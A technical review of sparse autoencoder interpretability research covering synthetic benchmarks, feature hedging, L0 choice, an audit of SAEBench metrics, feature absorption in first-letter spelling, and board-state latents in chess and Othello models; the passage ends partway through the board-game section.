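| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| L1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

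The Matryoshka SAE had the best features but one of the worst reconstructions. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction and the worst F1, so someone choosing by explained variance would have picked the SAE whose latents were least reliable as detectors.

The best SAE F1, about 0.88, is well below what the activations allow. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged an F1 of 0.974, so the information is in the activations and easy to extract. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they had labels and a tuned threshold for each feature, while an SAE latent counts as active whenever it is above zero.

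The code can also retain a feature that no single latent matches well. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained probes on 16 latents at a time. For single features among the 4,096 most common, the probes were over 99% accurate on nearly every SAE, including SAEs with an MCC as low as 0.56. The test sets had equal numbers of on and off cases, which is an easier standard than F1 on a rare feature. Still, most of the shortfall for common features seems to come from how poorly single latents match them, rather than from information missing from the code.

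Raising L0 makes latents miss fewer cases of their features but also activate more often when the features are off, so recall rises and precision falls. For BatchTopK, raising L0 from 20 active latents to 25 lowered F1 from 0.82 to 0.73. Someone checking whether a concept is absent from an input should care more about recall, and might reasonably prefer an SAE with a higher L0 even if its F1 is lower.

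To see why matching pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. As the overlap grew, matching pursuit explained more variance but its MCC and F1 fell, while every other design explained less variance. In a crowded space, some direction always fits the input fairly well, whether or not its feature is on. The same effect would let matching pursuit explain most of the variance in the 3,200-feature data even with a random dictionary.

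### Too few latents and feature hedging

A fair objection is that SAEs with 4,096 latents could not have represented 16,384 features cleanly. When a dictionary is too narrow for each feature to have its own latent, one latent mixes several correlated features, which is called feature hedging.

Suppose features A and B are orthogonal unit vectors, B is on in half of the activations where A is on, and the SAE has only one latent for both. If the latent adds A alone, it misses B half the time, and the average squared error on these activations is 0.5. If it adds A plus half of B, it is off by half of B every time, and the error is only 0.25. Mixing halves the error, but the latent's cosine similarity with A drops to 0.89, and editing the latent would also change B.

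Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs on language models are always narrower than the unknown number of features, so designers should aim for clean recovery with too few latents. That is a good reason to rank designs this way. They also argue that the errors must come from SAE designs and training because the data are linear by construction, but the results at 4,096 latents don't show how much of the error would disappear with a wider dictionary.

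### The same features with 16,384 latents

In October, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran the wider test in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. They gave each SAE one latent per feature and compared the usual designs with their own method, BeFOND. The figures below are averages over three training runs. "Rare F1" covers the rarest quarter of the features, and a latent counts as dead if it was never active on a million test activations.

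| | MCC, 4,096 latents | MCC, 16,384 latents | F1, 16,384 latents | Rare F1, 16,384 latents | Dead latents of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.745 | 0.483 | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.725 | 0.536 | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.756 | 0.583 | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| L1 | 0.602 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.524 | 149 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.708 | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
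| BeFOND | 0.812 | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0.3 |

The two MCC columns average over different numbers of pairs. The wider SAEs are scored on rare features that the narrow ones could leave unmatched, so a lower average doesn't mean they found fewer features. But the JumpReLU SAE left half of its latents unused, so extra width alone doesn't produce a complete dictionary.

Vafaii and colleagues raised MCC considerably by retraining three of the designs with methods for reviving dead latents, a different schedule and a new L0. In one run each, MCC rose to 0.812 for BatchTopK, 0.841 for Matryoshka and 0.861 for JumpReLU. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that training is much of the problem. Before these changes, matching pursuit did better than all the other standard designs. Its tendency to fit overlap noise seems to do the most harm when the dictionary is too narrow.

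BeFOND searches for each input's code instead of computing it with an encoder. During the search, latents with overlapping directions suppress one another, so that once one latent accounts for part of the activation, the others can't account for the same part. BeFOND also changes how the dictionary is learned. In ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature is on. With rates from 40% down to 0.05%, the rarest feature's direction would be learned 800 times more slowly than the most common one's. Adam, an optimiser used to train many SAEs, reduces this ratio, but in an idealised case that Vafaii and colleagues analyse, it is still at least the square root of 800, or about 28. BeFOND's update is designed to cancel the dependence on frequency. The slow learning of rare directions probably also contributed to the loss of rare features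 in the 3,200-feature data.

The F1 of 0.970 isn't comparable with the 0.88 from the original benchmark, because Vafaii and colleagues turned off the rule that scales a child's size with its parent's and paired each latent with a different feature before computing F1. The first change may also favour BeFOND, because its latents are either on or off and the features now vary less in size. The gain was much smaller on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, where the best single latents of BeFOND with 524,288 latents predicted labelled concepts with 78.9% accuracy, against 77.4% for the best standard SAE trained on the same amount of data. BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

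### Setting L0 wrongly

Latents can mix features even when the SAE has enough latents. To rule out other causes, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used orthogonal features, gave the SAE one latent per feature, and varied only L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest model had five features, with two on at a time on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. At an L0 of 2, a BatchTopK SAE learned all five directions. At 1.8, the latents for the other four features each also contained some of the first feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, they contained a negative component of that direction instead. In a language model, the same process might give a latent for French poetry a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

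The SAE with an L0 of 1.8 started at the true dictionary, and training moved it away. So a wrong dictionary can score better than the true one on BatchTopK's objective, at least when L0 is too low. A low L0 can't explain BatchTopK's failure on the 3,200-feature data, where L0 was right.

The larger model had 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 on at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at three values of L0:

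- At 11, the SAE learned every feature.
- At 18, it learned many features correctly, but other latents were mixtures.
- At 5, every latent was affected, especially those for common features.

They also took a perfect SAE, with the true directions in both encoder and decoder, and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE with the wrong directions had an error of 2.73. When eleven features are on and an SAE can use only five latents, it reconstructs the input better if each latent covers parts of several features. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against L0, and on such a plot the perfect SAE would look worse than the wrong one at every L0 below 11.

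The true L0 of a real model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that can be measured without it. A clean latent's direction should have almost no projection onto most activations, because its feature is usually off, whereas a mixed latent responds to every feature it contains. In the 50-feature model, this background response was lowest when L0 was 11. On Gemma-2-2B, latents best predicted labelled concepts at the same L0 that the method picked. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

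It is less clear that a single correct L0 exists when the dictionary is narrow and the features form a hierarchy. On SynthSAEBench, BatchTopK had a better F1 at an L0 of 20 than at 25, but a slightly better MCC at 25, which is the true L0 for the 4,096 most common features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the lower optimum for F1 to feature absorption.

### Auditing the scores that researchers use on real models

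On language models, researchers have to rank SAEs by scores other than MCC and F1. Many of these scores come from *SAEBench*, in which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released eight evaluations and results for more than 200 SAEs. In a March 2025 update, they reported that Matryoshka SAEs did best on several of the evaluations, including SCR and TPP.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained only on male professors and female nurses, which learns to rely on gender as well as profession. The test deletes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of its lost accuracy at predicting profession the classifier recovers. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each class, such as each profession. It deletes the N latents that matter most to one probe and checks that only that probe gets worse.

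In May 2026, Chanin audited six of the suite's scores. He repeated each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, followed four SAEs through training on Gemma-2-2B, and trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench to compare their scores on synthetic versions of three of the tests with their true MCC. The table gives some of the results. The smallest reliable difference is the gap needed to distinguish two SAEs, each evaluated once, from variation between seeds, and equals 3.93 times the standard deviation between seeds. The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the score ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC and −1 if it reverses that order.

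| | Score | Smallest reliable difference | Change during training | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | rose in all 4 SAEs | no direct test |
| Probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | rose in all 4 | 0.70 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 | fell in 2 of 4 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 | fell in all 4 | −0.64 |
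| TPP, 10 deleted | 0.025 | 0.039 | rose in all 4 | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 deleted | 0.345 | 0.039 | fell in all 4 | 0.60 |

With ten deletions, TPP's smallest reliable difference was larger than the score itself. With 500 deletions, TPP and SCR scores both got worse as training continued, so a partly trained SAE could score higher than the finished one.

SCR and TPP also did poorly when compared with the ground truth. Chanin included a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and values, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR with ten deletions. On variants of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. TPP tracked MCC better when it targeted features that the SAEs were too narrow to have latents for than when it targeted features they should have learned. Chanin suggests that TPP responds to some kind of mixing between features, and he recommends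 using neither score.

The audit doesn't establish why they fail, but the fixed number of deletions is probably part of the reason. In the synthetic SCR tasks, the unwanted concept was either a single feature or "one of these two features". A perfect SAE needs only one or two deletions to remove it, and any further deletions can only damage something else. An SAE that spreads the concept over many latents has more to gain from a large number of deletions. This would also fit TPP's scores, which rose during training in all four SAEs with ten deletions and fell in all four with fifty. It can't fully explain SCR, which fell in the two BatchTopK SAEs even with two deletions. SCR also depends on how the test trains its classifier. Changing the batch size from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with MCC from 0.79 to 0.54.

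These failures weaken the 2025 evidence for Matryoshka SAEs but not the overall case for them, because Matryoshka SAEs also scored highest against SynthSAEBench's true features when the dictionary was narrow.

Sparse probing on 113 datasets, a version of the test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, was the most reliable score. Chanin credits the number of datasets, since averaging over 113 instead of the older probing test's five makes the result depend less on any one of them. Chanin also credits the use of cross-validation to choose each probe's regularisation strength, which makes the probes less sensitive to training settings.

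Small differences are hard to detect even with this score. Chanin trained four close variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two came from the 113-dataset test, and one came from RAVEL, a causal editing test of the kind that Korznikov and colleagues used.

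Probing scores also don't measure the dictionary's directions, because the test uses only the encoder's output. When Chanin shuffled the directions among the latents of a Gemma SAE, the SAE's score on the 113 datasets stayed at 0.881. An SAE with random weights and about the same L0 scored 0.745, so, as with the frozen baselines, a score well above chance isn't evidence of learned features.

A good probing score for a concept doesn't prove that the SAE has a latent for it. In two variants of the synthetic data, scores for features beyond the SAE's width rose and fell with the quality of its latents. Chanin attributes this to the probes reading those features from correlated latents.

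## First letters of words: how features split and absorb one another

When a specific feature occurs only alongside a general one, as in SynthSAEBench's trees, training can produce feature absorption, in which the general feature's latent doesn't fire when the specific feature is present and the specific feature's latent represents both. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered this in *A is for Absorption* (2024; NeurIPS 2025), using the first letter of a word as the known variable.

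### A label for every token

A language model receives each token as a single unit rather than as a string of letters, so it has to learn spelling indirectly. Gemma-2-2B names first letters reliably when its prompt contains a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T". Chanin and colleagues took the tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, placed them in such prompts, and recorded the activation at each one. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest.

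They then looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, one or two latents pointed clearly closer to the probe than the rest. But no SAE's latents matched the probes' F1. As on SynthSAEBench, raising L0 improved the latents' recall but lowered their precision. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest values.

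### A latent for S that misses "short"

One SAE, at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 was 0.81. In a sample prompt, it was active on most S words but inactive on "short", which both the probe and the model handled correctly. Another latent that responded to variants of "short" was active instead.

The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the "short" latent's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model was using the S component, which the SAE had stored in a latent that anyone reading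 the labels would think represented only the word "short".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own L1 and TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B and L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B. Wider dictionaries and lower L0 made it more common, and the rate varied widely between letters. Jakub Dvořák (2026), in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, repeated the spelling measurement on Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents at layer 12. The absorption rate averaged 3.2%, but was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445.

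The missed words have no obvious pattern, so someone who checks the S latent on a few dozen examples could easily conclude that it detects every S word.

### Why training rewards absorption

Suppose the feature "starts with S" is present without the feature "short" in 20% of activations and with it in another 10%, and "short" never appears without "starts with S". An SAE can give each feature its own latent, or it can add the S direction to the "short" latent and leave the S latent inactive on that word.

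| Features that are on | Share of activations | Active latents, separate | Active latents, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| S and "short" | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If each feature always has the same size, both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly. Absorption uses a quarter fewer active latents, so any training method that rewards sparsity will push toward it. But the S latent is then active in only 20 of every 30 cases where S is on, so its recall falls from 100% to 67%.

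Chanin and colleagues prove the same thing for L1 SAEs, using a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Let p₁₀ be the probability that the parent (here S) is on alone and p₁₁ the probability that parent and child are both on. The average sum of the two latents' values is

p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ)

In the example, this falls from 0.4 to 0.3 as δ rises from 0 to 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Even a little absorption lowers the loss, so gradient descent can reach full absorption in small steps.

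The proof lets the child latent's direction grow longer as it absorbs the parent's direction. Many SAEs keep every direction at length 1, so the latent's value grows instead. The sum is then p₁₀ + p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)), which falls from 0.4 to about 0.34. This reduction is smaller than in the proof, but absorption still always lowers the penalty.

Small trained SAEs behaved as the proof predicts. Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features. It learned all four features perfectly when they were independent. When the second feature could be active only if the first was, the first latent turned off whenever the second feature was active, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features showed the same pattern, although it has no L1 penalty. When the number of active latents is fixed,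 absorption frees a latent to reconstruct something else.

Absorption was less complete when the parent's size varied. In one such model, the parent's latent had a value of 0.22 when both features were on at size 1, compared with 1.00 when the parent was on alone. The child's latent supplied the other 0.78 of the parent's direction. When the parent's size was 0.75, its latent did not activate, because the child's latent already supplied slightly more than that. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It also occurred when the child was sometimes on without the parent.

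### Splitting, absorption and where the information goes

In feature splitting, several more specific latents replace one general latent. In a layer-0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. Either latent alone misses many L words, but both have recognisable labels, and together they cover the letter. Splitting therefore loses no information about the letter if the reader finds all the latents, but very fine splitting can spread a variable over more latents than anyone would check.

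Absorption removes information from the latent a reader would consult but not from the code as a whole. In the example, S is on 30% of the time, so its value carries 0.88 bits. After absorption, the S latent's activity supplies only about 0.45 of those bits, because S can now be on when the latent is off. But S is on exactly when either the S latent or the "short" latent is active, so the two together still supply all 0.88 bits, and the information gap is zero even though the single-latent match is poor.

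Partial absorption can lose information about the parent feature's magnitude. Once the parent's latent is inactive, no latent represents a further drop in that magnitude, and the difference becomes part of the reconstruction error.

Both problems lower the recall of the best latent, but adding latents to a probe helps tell them apart. When Chanin and colleagues let a probe for L use two latents instead of one, its F1 rose by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. They count a latent as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. An absorbing latent usually covers the variants of a single word, so it adds too little to pass this threshold. An auditor who stops adding latents when F1 levels off will find the splits but miss the absorption.

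Absorption also limits how well latents can be used to control the model's output. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma gave for a word by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and activating the latent for another. The edit often succeeded with the best SAEs, at layers 7–9, but it worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since setting the S latent to zero does nothing if it was already inactive and the "short" latent is still adding the S direction.

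### Two ways to measure absorption

The original metric relies on ablation, which means setting a latent to zero and measuring the effect on the model's output. It has four steps:

1. Use small probes to find the main latents for a letter, including any split ones.
2. Collect the words on which every main latent is silent but the probe on the activation gives the right letter.
3. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the model's answer. The measure is the model's score for the right letter minus its average score for the other 25.
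4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the letter's probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe gets right. Chanin and colleagues think it is probably an underestimate, because it ignores cases where the main latent is weakly active or where several latents share the absorbed feature. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original token has little effect.

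Karvonen and colleagues replaced ablation with projection in SAEBench so that the metric would work at every layer and detect partial absorption. They measure how much each active latent adds along the probe's direction. Let M be the total from the main latents and A the total from the other latents that contribute positively. If M is smaller than the activation's own component along that direction, the word's score is

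absorption = A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is zero. In the toy example with partial absorption, M is 0.22 and A is 0.78, so the score is 78%. The ablation metric would count no absorption there because the main latent still activates.

The projection metric has several versions. Karvonen and colleagues list settings with no minimum cosine for an absorbing latent and no maximum number of absorbing latents. *AbsTopK* (2025) requires a cosine of at least 0.025 and 40% of the activation's component, and attributes these values to SAEBench. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allows up to three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1, and requires 40% from them combined. Absorption scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

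Without a minimum cosine, chance overlaps can raise the score considerably. Suppose 60 other latents are active on a word, each as strongly as the main latent, and their directions are random in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. About half will have a positive cosine with the probe, averaging 0.017, so together they contribute about 0.5. The main latent's cosine is about 0.6, and it contributes the same amount. If that contribution is even slightly less than the activation's component along the probe, the score is about 45%, although nothing has been absorbed. Requiring a cosine of at least 0.1 would remove nearly all of these overlaps.

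Chanin left the absorption metric out of his audit of SAEBench because it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't meant as a general measure of quality. The audit therefore doesn't estimate how much absorption scores vary between random seeds.

### Does the projection metric over-report?

In August 2026, Dvořák argued that it does. Nearly all evidence about absorption comes from first letters, so he ran both kinds of metric on a different property, whether a token is capitalised. The projection metric flagged a single dominant latent on 12% of 130 tokens, versus 3% with a random direction. The ablation metric found no absorption among 727 candidate tokens in Gemma-2-2B and 273 in Gemma-2-9B.

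Dvořák's controls rule out two simple explanations. Gemma-2-9B could do the task, since it identified capitalised tokens with 91% accuracy. The ablation metric also worked at that layer, since it found absorption in 4.5% of spelling cases. When Dvořák made the spelling prompts harder until accuracy fell to about 90%, the metric still found absorption in 1.7–3.5% of cases. Even at a rate of 1.7%, the chance of finding no cases among 273 tokens is only about 1%, so the two properties do differ on the ablation metric.

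But this doesn't show that the projection metric over-reports absorption, because the true rate is unknown and the ablation metric misses some cases by design. Dvořák suggests that the SAE may spread capitalisation over several latents through feature hedging. If so, perhaps no single latent leads the others by enough for the ablation metric to count the case as absorption.

The metrics also give very different results for spelling, so the gap between them is not specific to capitalisation. As the model's spelling accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, the ablation rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0%, while the projection rate stayed at about 60%. Dvořák's 12% isn't a measurement of Karvonen and colleagues' score, because he counted tokens with one dominant latent, whereas they add up the contributions of many.

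Ablation tests whether the model relies on the substitute latent. For someone reading an SAE's labels, it matters more whether the main latent is inactive when the property is present, which is a failure even if the model never uses the substitute. Dvořák's result is a good reason not to treat a projection score as evidence about what the model uses, and to compare it with the score for a random direction. The result is weak evidence about how often latents fail because, as he acknowledges, it rests on one property with enough data, one model family and one type of SAE.

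### How Matryoshka training reduces absorption

A Matryoshka SAE resists absorption because the first portion of its dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own. The latent for S is likely to be in that portion because S is on more often than "short". Suppose it is, and the latent for "short" comes later. If the "short" latent absorbs S, the full dictionary still reconstructs "short" perfectly, but the first portion has no active latent for either feature. Its squared error on that word is 2, compared with 1 if the S latent had been active. Both features are on in 10% of activations, so absorption adds 0.1 to the first portion's average error, which counts against the 0.1 reduction in the average number of active latents.

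If parent and child are in the same portion, however, the nested losses do nothing to separate them.

The early portions are also narrow dictionaries, so they are prone to hedging. The losses for the larger portions push a mixed direction back towards S, but the result is a compromise.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption at the usual values of L0. Absorption got worse with width in every design, but only slightly in the Matryoshka SAEs. But they reconstructed activations less well, ranking fifth of the seven at an L0 below 100, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs. Above an L0 of 200, they often had no advantage on the other tests either.

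### Two hundred runs with neither recovery nor merging

In theory, an SAE trained on nested features should show absorption. In the research agenda MAIS, Lionel Levine proves that for two nested features, the best possible dictionary under exact sparse coding has one direction for the parent and another for the parent and child combined. The agenda lists when absorption happens in practice as an open problem. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, September 2026) reported the first measurements with many features.

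The data had 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 possible parent–child pairs. Each ordinary feature was on in 1 of 32 activations, with a size between 1 and 2. Plascencia varied the share of pairs that were nested, the L1 penalty and the dictionary size. Full recovery meant each of the 256 features had its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between them. A merge meant one latent's direction was almost entirely a mixture of two features, with a cosine of at most 0.9 to each.

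None of the 200 SAEs recovered every feature, and none contained a merge. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the median feature's best cosine with any latent averaged only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. Only 0.4% of features had a matching latent. Training twice as long in one setting changed almost nothing. A training method that used less compute, run 3,300 times over the full range of settings, also produced no full recoveries or merges. However, a third of those SAEs had only 128 latents and could not have recovered every feature.

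The SAEs failed just as badly when no features were nested, so their failure doesn't depend on absorption and can't show that absorption is rare. Their codes were also 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, with about 75 to 123 latents active at once in a 64-dimensional space. With that many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct almost anything without finding the features. Simply raising the penalty doesn't seem to fix this, since the largest penalty gave denser codes than the moderate ones.

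The data were also difficult, because even a perfect dictionary would have been ambiguous for many of these activations. Under the rule Barin-Pacela and colleagues found, a search with the true dictionary needs about 55 dimensions when 8 of 256 features are on, and about 65 when 10 are on.

The definition of a merge would also miss most partial absorption. If the "short" latent were the "short" direction plus 0.12 of the S direction, its cosine with "short" would be 0.99, well above the 0.9 limit. The experiment does show that a theorem about the best possible dictionary need not apply to the one that training finds. Absorption did appear in earlier toy studies with fewer features, including one by Bussmann and colleagues on a similar hierarchy.

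### Do larger SAEs recover the parent?

A month later, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) gave a more hopeful account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network builds every representation from a fixed set of atomic features, with at most K on at a time. They prove that if the features occur in enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes the representations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many latents at once.

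Their main result is that a dictionary too small for all the atomic features still recovers the most common ones, provided that it uses K latents at a time and its loss is close to the lowest possible. A further theorem covers families in which a parent feature is on whenever one of its two children is on. A large enough dictionary has latents whose activity closely matches the parent and each child, at least for the more common families. The guarantee is weak for rare features, and the share of latents it covers can shrink towards zero as the dictionary grows.

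This result appears to conflict with the proof that training rewards absorption because the two rest on different assumptions. Chanin and colleagues gave every feature a fixed size, so one latent could represent parent and child together. Peng and colleagues let the sizes vary independently, so no single direction can reproduce every combination of the two. They also let the SAE use as many latents at once as there are active features, with no reward for using fewer. Absorption then has no sparsity benefit and makes the reconstruction worse.

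The theory also predicts that a parent feature can disappear and return as the dictionary grows. In a family with "pet", "cat" and "dog", an SAE with one latent for the family learns a mixture that is active on every pet. With two latents, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent covers pets in general. With three, it can learn each feature separately.

Peng and colleagues tested this with TopK SAEs on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents. The known variables again included spelling, this time the first letter and first two letters of 200,000 common English words. The table shows how many words with each beginning activated the latent for "a" in three of the Gemini SAEs.

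| Latents in dictionary | Active per text | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the words that the "a" latent missed. With 131,072, the "a" latent covered nearly all of them again, and the two-letter latents remained. The change in the latents' directions also fits the theory. If every two-letter latent had absorbed "a", their directions would share a component, and the median cosine between these latents fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. Across spelling, geography and biological classification, average F1 was highest at one of the two largest sizes for every level of the hierarchy.

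However, the larger SAEs were also allowed more active latents. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller ones 128 active latents as well, the dip in the middle disappeared. They conclude that allowing too few active latents may be the main cause of splitting. The return of "a" is therefore better evidence for raising L0 than for widening the dictionary.

That also helps explain why Karvonen and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs. They averaged over the same range of L0 at every width. A wider dictionary therefore had more specific latents that could absorb a general feature, but no more room to keep the general latent active. The type of model may also matter, because Peng and colleagues studied vectors for whole texts and have not yet tested the theory on activations inside a language model.

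Plascencia's results are consistent with the theory, because his SAEs didn't meet its conditions. The theorems apply to codes with at most K active latents, and his codes had many times that number. Peng and colleagues used an easier setting for their simulations of nested features. They used a hard limit on active latents instead of an L1 penalty, and placed 3,072 features in 512 dimensions with exactly 8 active at a time. The rule from Barin-Pacela and colleagues requires only about 95 dimensions for this case.

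Nobody knows K for a real language model, and raising L0 lowers precision. On Gemma, raising L0 from 22 to 445 cut absorption from 12.7% to 1.0%, but 445 is well above the range where first-letter latents had their best F1.

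## Board positions in chess and Othello models

A language model trained on board games provides more than a hundred known variables at every move, compared with one per token for the first letter of a word. They are known because the moves played so far determine what is on each square.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and a line of discs trapped between two opposing discs changes colour. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but 99.99% of the model's predicted moves are legal. ChessGPT has the same architecture and was trained on 16 million human games in standard notation, and 99.8% of its moves are legal. There are far too many possible games to memorise, so both models probably compute the board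 position from the moves.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained linear probes that read the squares from the model's activations with 99.4% accuracy. They then removed the probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes, which did no better than chance. So OthelloGPT seems to hold only one linear copy of the board for an SAE to find. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, concluded that seven language models trained on Othello moves all learn the board.

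The models also use this information. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) gave their own chess model an opening in which a white pawn could capture a black one. The model assigned the capture a probability of 75.8%. They then edited the activations along the probes' directions to move two black pawns in the model's representation of the board, leaving the white pawn with no legal moves. The capture's probability fell to almost nothing, and the model assigned 76% to moving a different pawn.

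### Coverage and board reconstruction

The first large test of SAEs on such models was *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues. They trained more than 500 SAEs with 4,096 or 8,192 latents for each game, using activations after the sixth layer. The known variables for chess were 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares, or 768 properties, plus strategic properties such as whether a piece is pinned. For Othello, they were the player's and the opponent's discs on 64 squares, or 128 properties.

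Their first measure, coverage, is about single-latent match. It takes the best latent for each property and averages the F1 scores:

coverage = average over properties g of maxᵢ F1(latent i, g)

A latent counts as on when its value exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues tried values of t from 0 to 0.9 and kept the best result.

The second measure, board reconstruction, tests how well labelled latents recover the whole board. On 1,000 games, each latent gets a label for every property that holds at least 95% of the time when the latent is on. On 1,000 new games, the reconstruction places a piece on a square whenever any latent with that label is on. The score is the F1 of these predictions, ignoring empty squares.

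The labels require high precision but not high recall because a model might store patterns of pieces rather than separate squares, as Karvonen explains in a blog post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*. Chess experts remember realistic positions much better than random ones, which suggests that they store patterns too.

### One knight on one square

The post describes latent 172 of a ChessGPT SAE. When this latent is active at all, a white knight is on f3 98% of the time and a black bishop is on g4 79% of the time.

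Suppose 1,000 test positions have a white knight on f3, and latent 172 is active in 300 positions, 294 of which have that knight. Its precision is 0.98 and its recall is 0.294, so its F1 is only 0.45. If no other latent does better, the knight on f3 counts as 0.45 in the coverage average.

Suppose two more latents respond to other patterns that include this knight. Each is also on in 300 positions, the knight is on f3 in 294 of them, and no two of the three latents are ever on in the same position. All three get the label "white knight on f3", and together they detect 882 of the 1,000 knights with 18 false alarms. The F1 for reconstruction is 0.93, although no single latent scores above 0.45.

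The threshold t also affects which pieces the rule finds. For example, a board might have both the knight and the bishop, with latent 172 at 60% of its maximum. With t = 0, the latent has a label for the knight but not the bishop, which is present only 79% of the time, below the required 95%. The rule therefore finds the knight but misses the bishop unless another latent identifies it. With t = 50%, the bishop is present 98% of the time, so the latent has both labels and the rule finds both pieces. But the rule then can't use the latent on boards where it is below half its maximum.

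An active latent with a high-precision label is good evidence that the piece is there, but inactivity is weak evidence that the piece is absent, because another latent may cover that case or the autoencoder may have no latent for it.

### SAEs, probes and untrained networks

The table shows the best scores that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found. The untrained networks have the same architecture but random weights.

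| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
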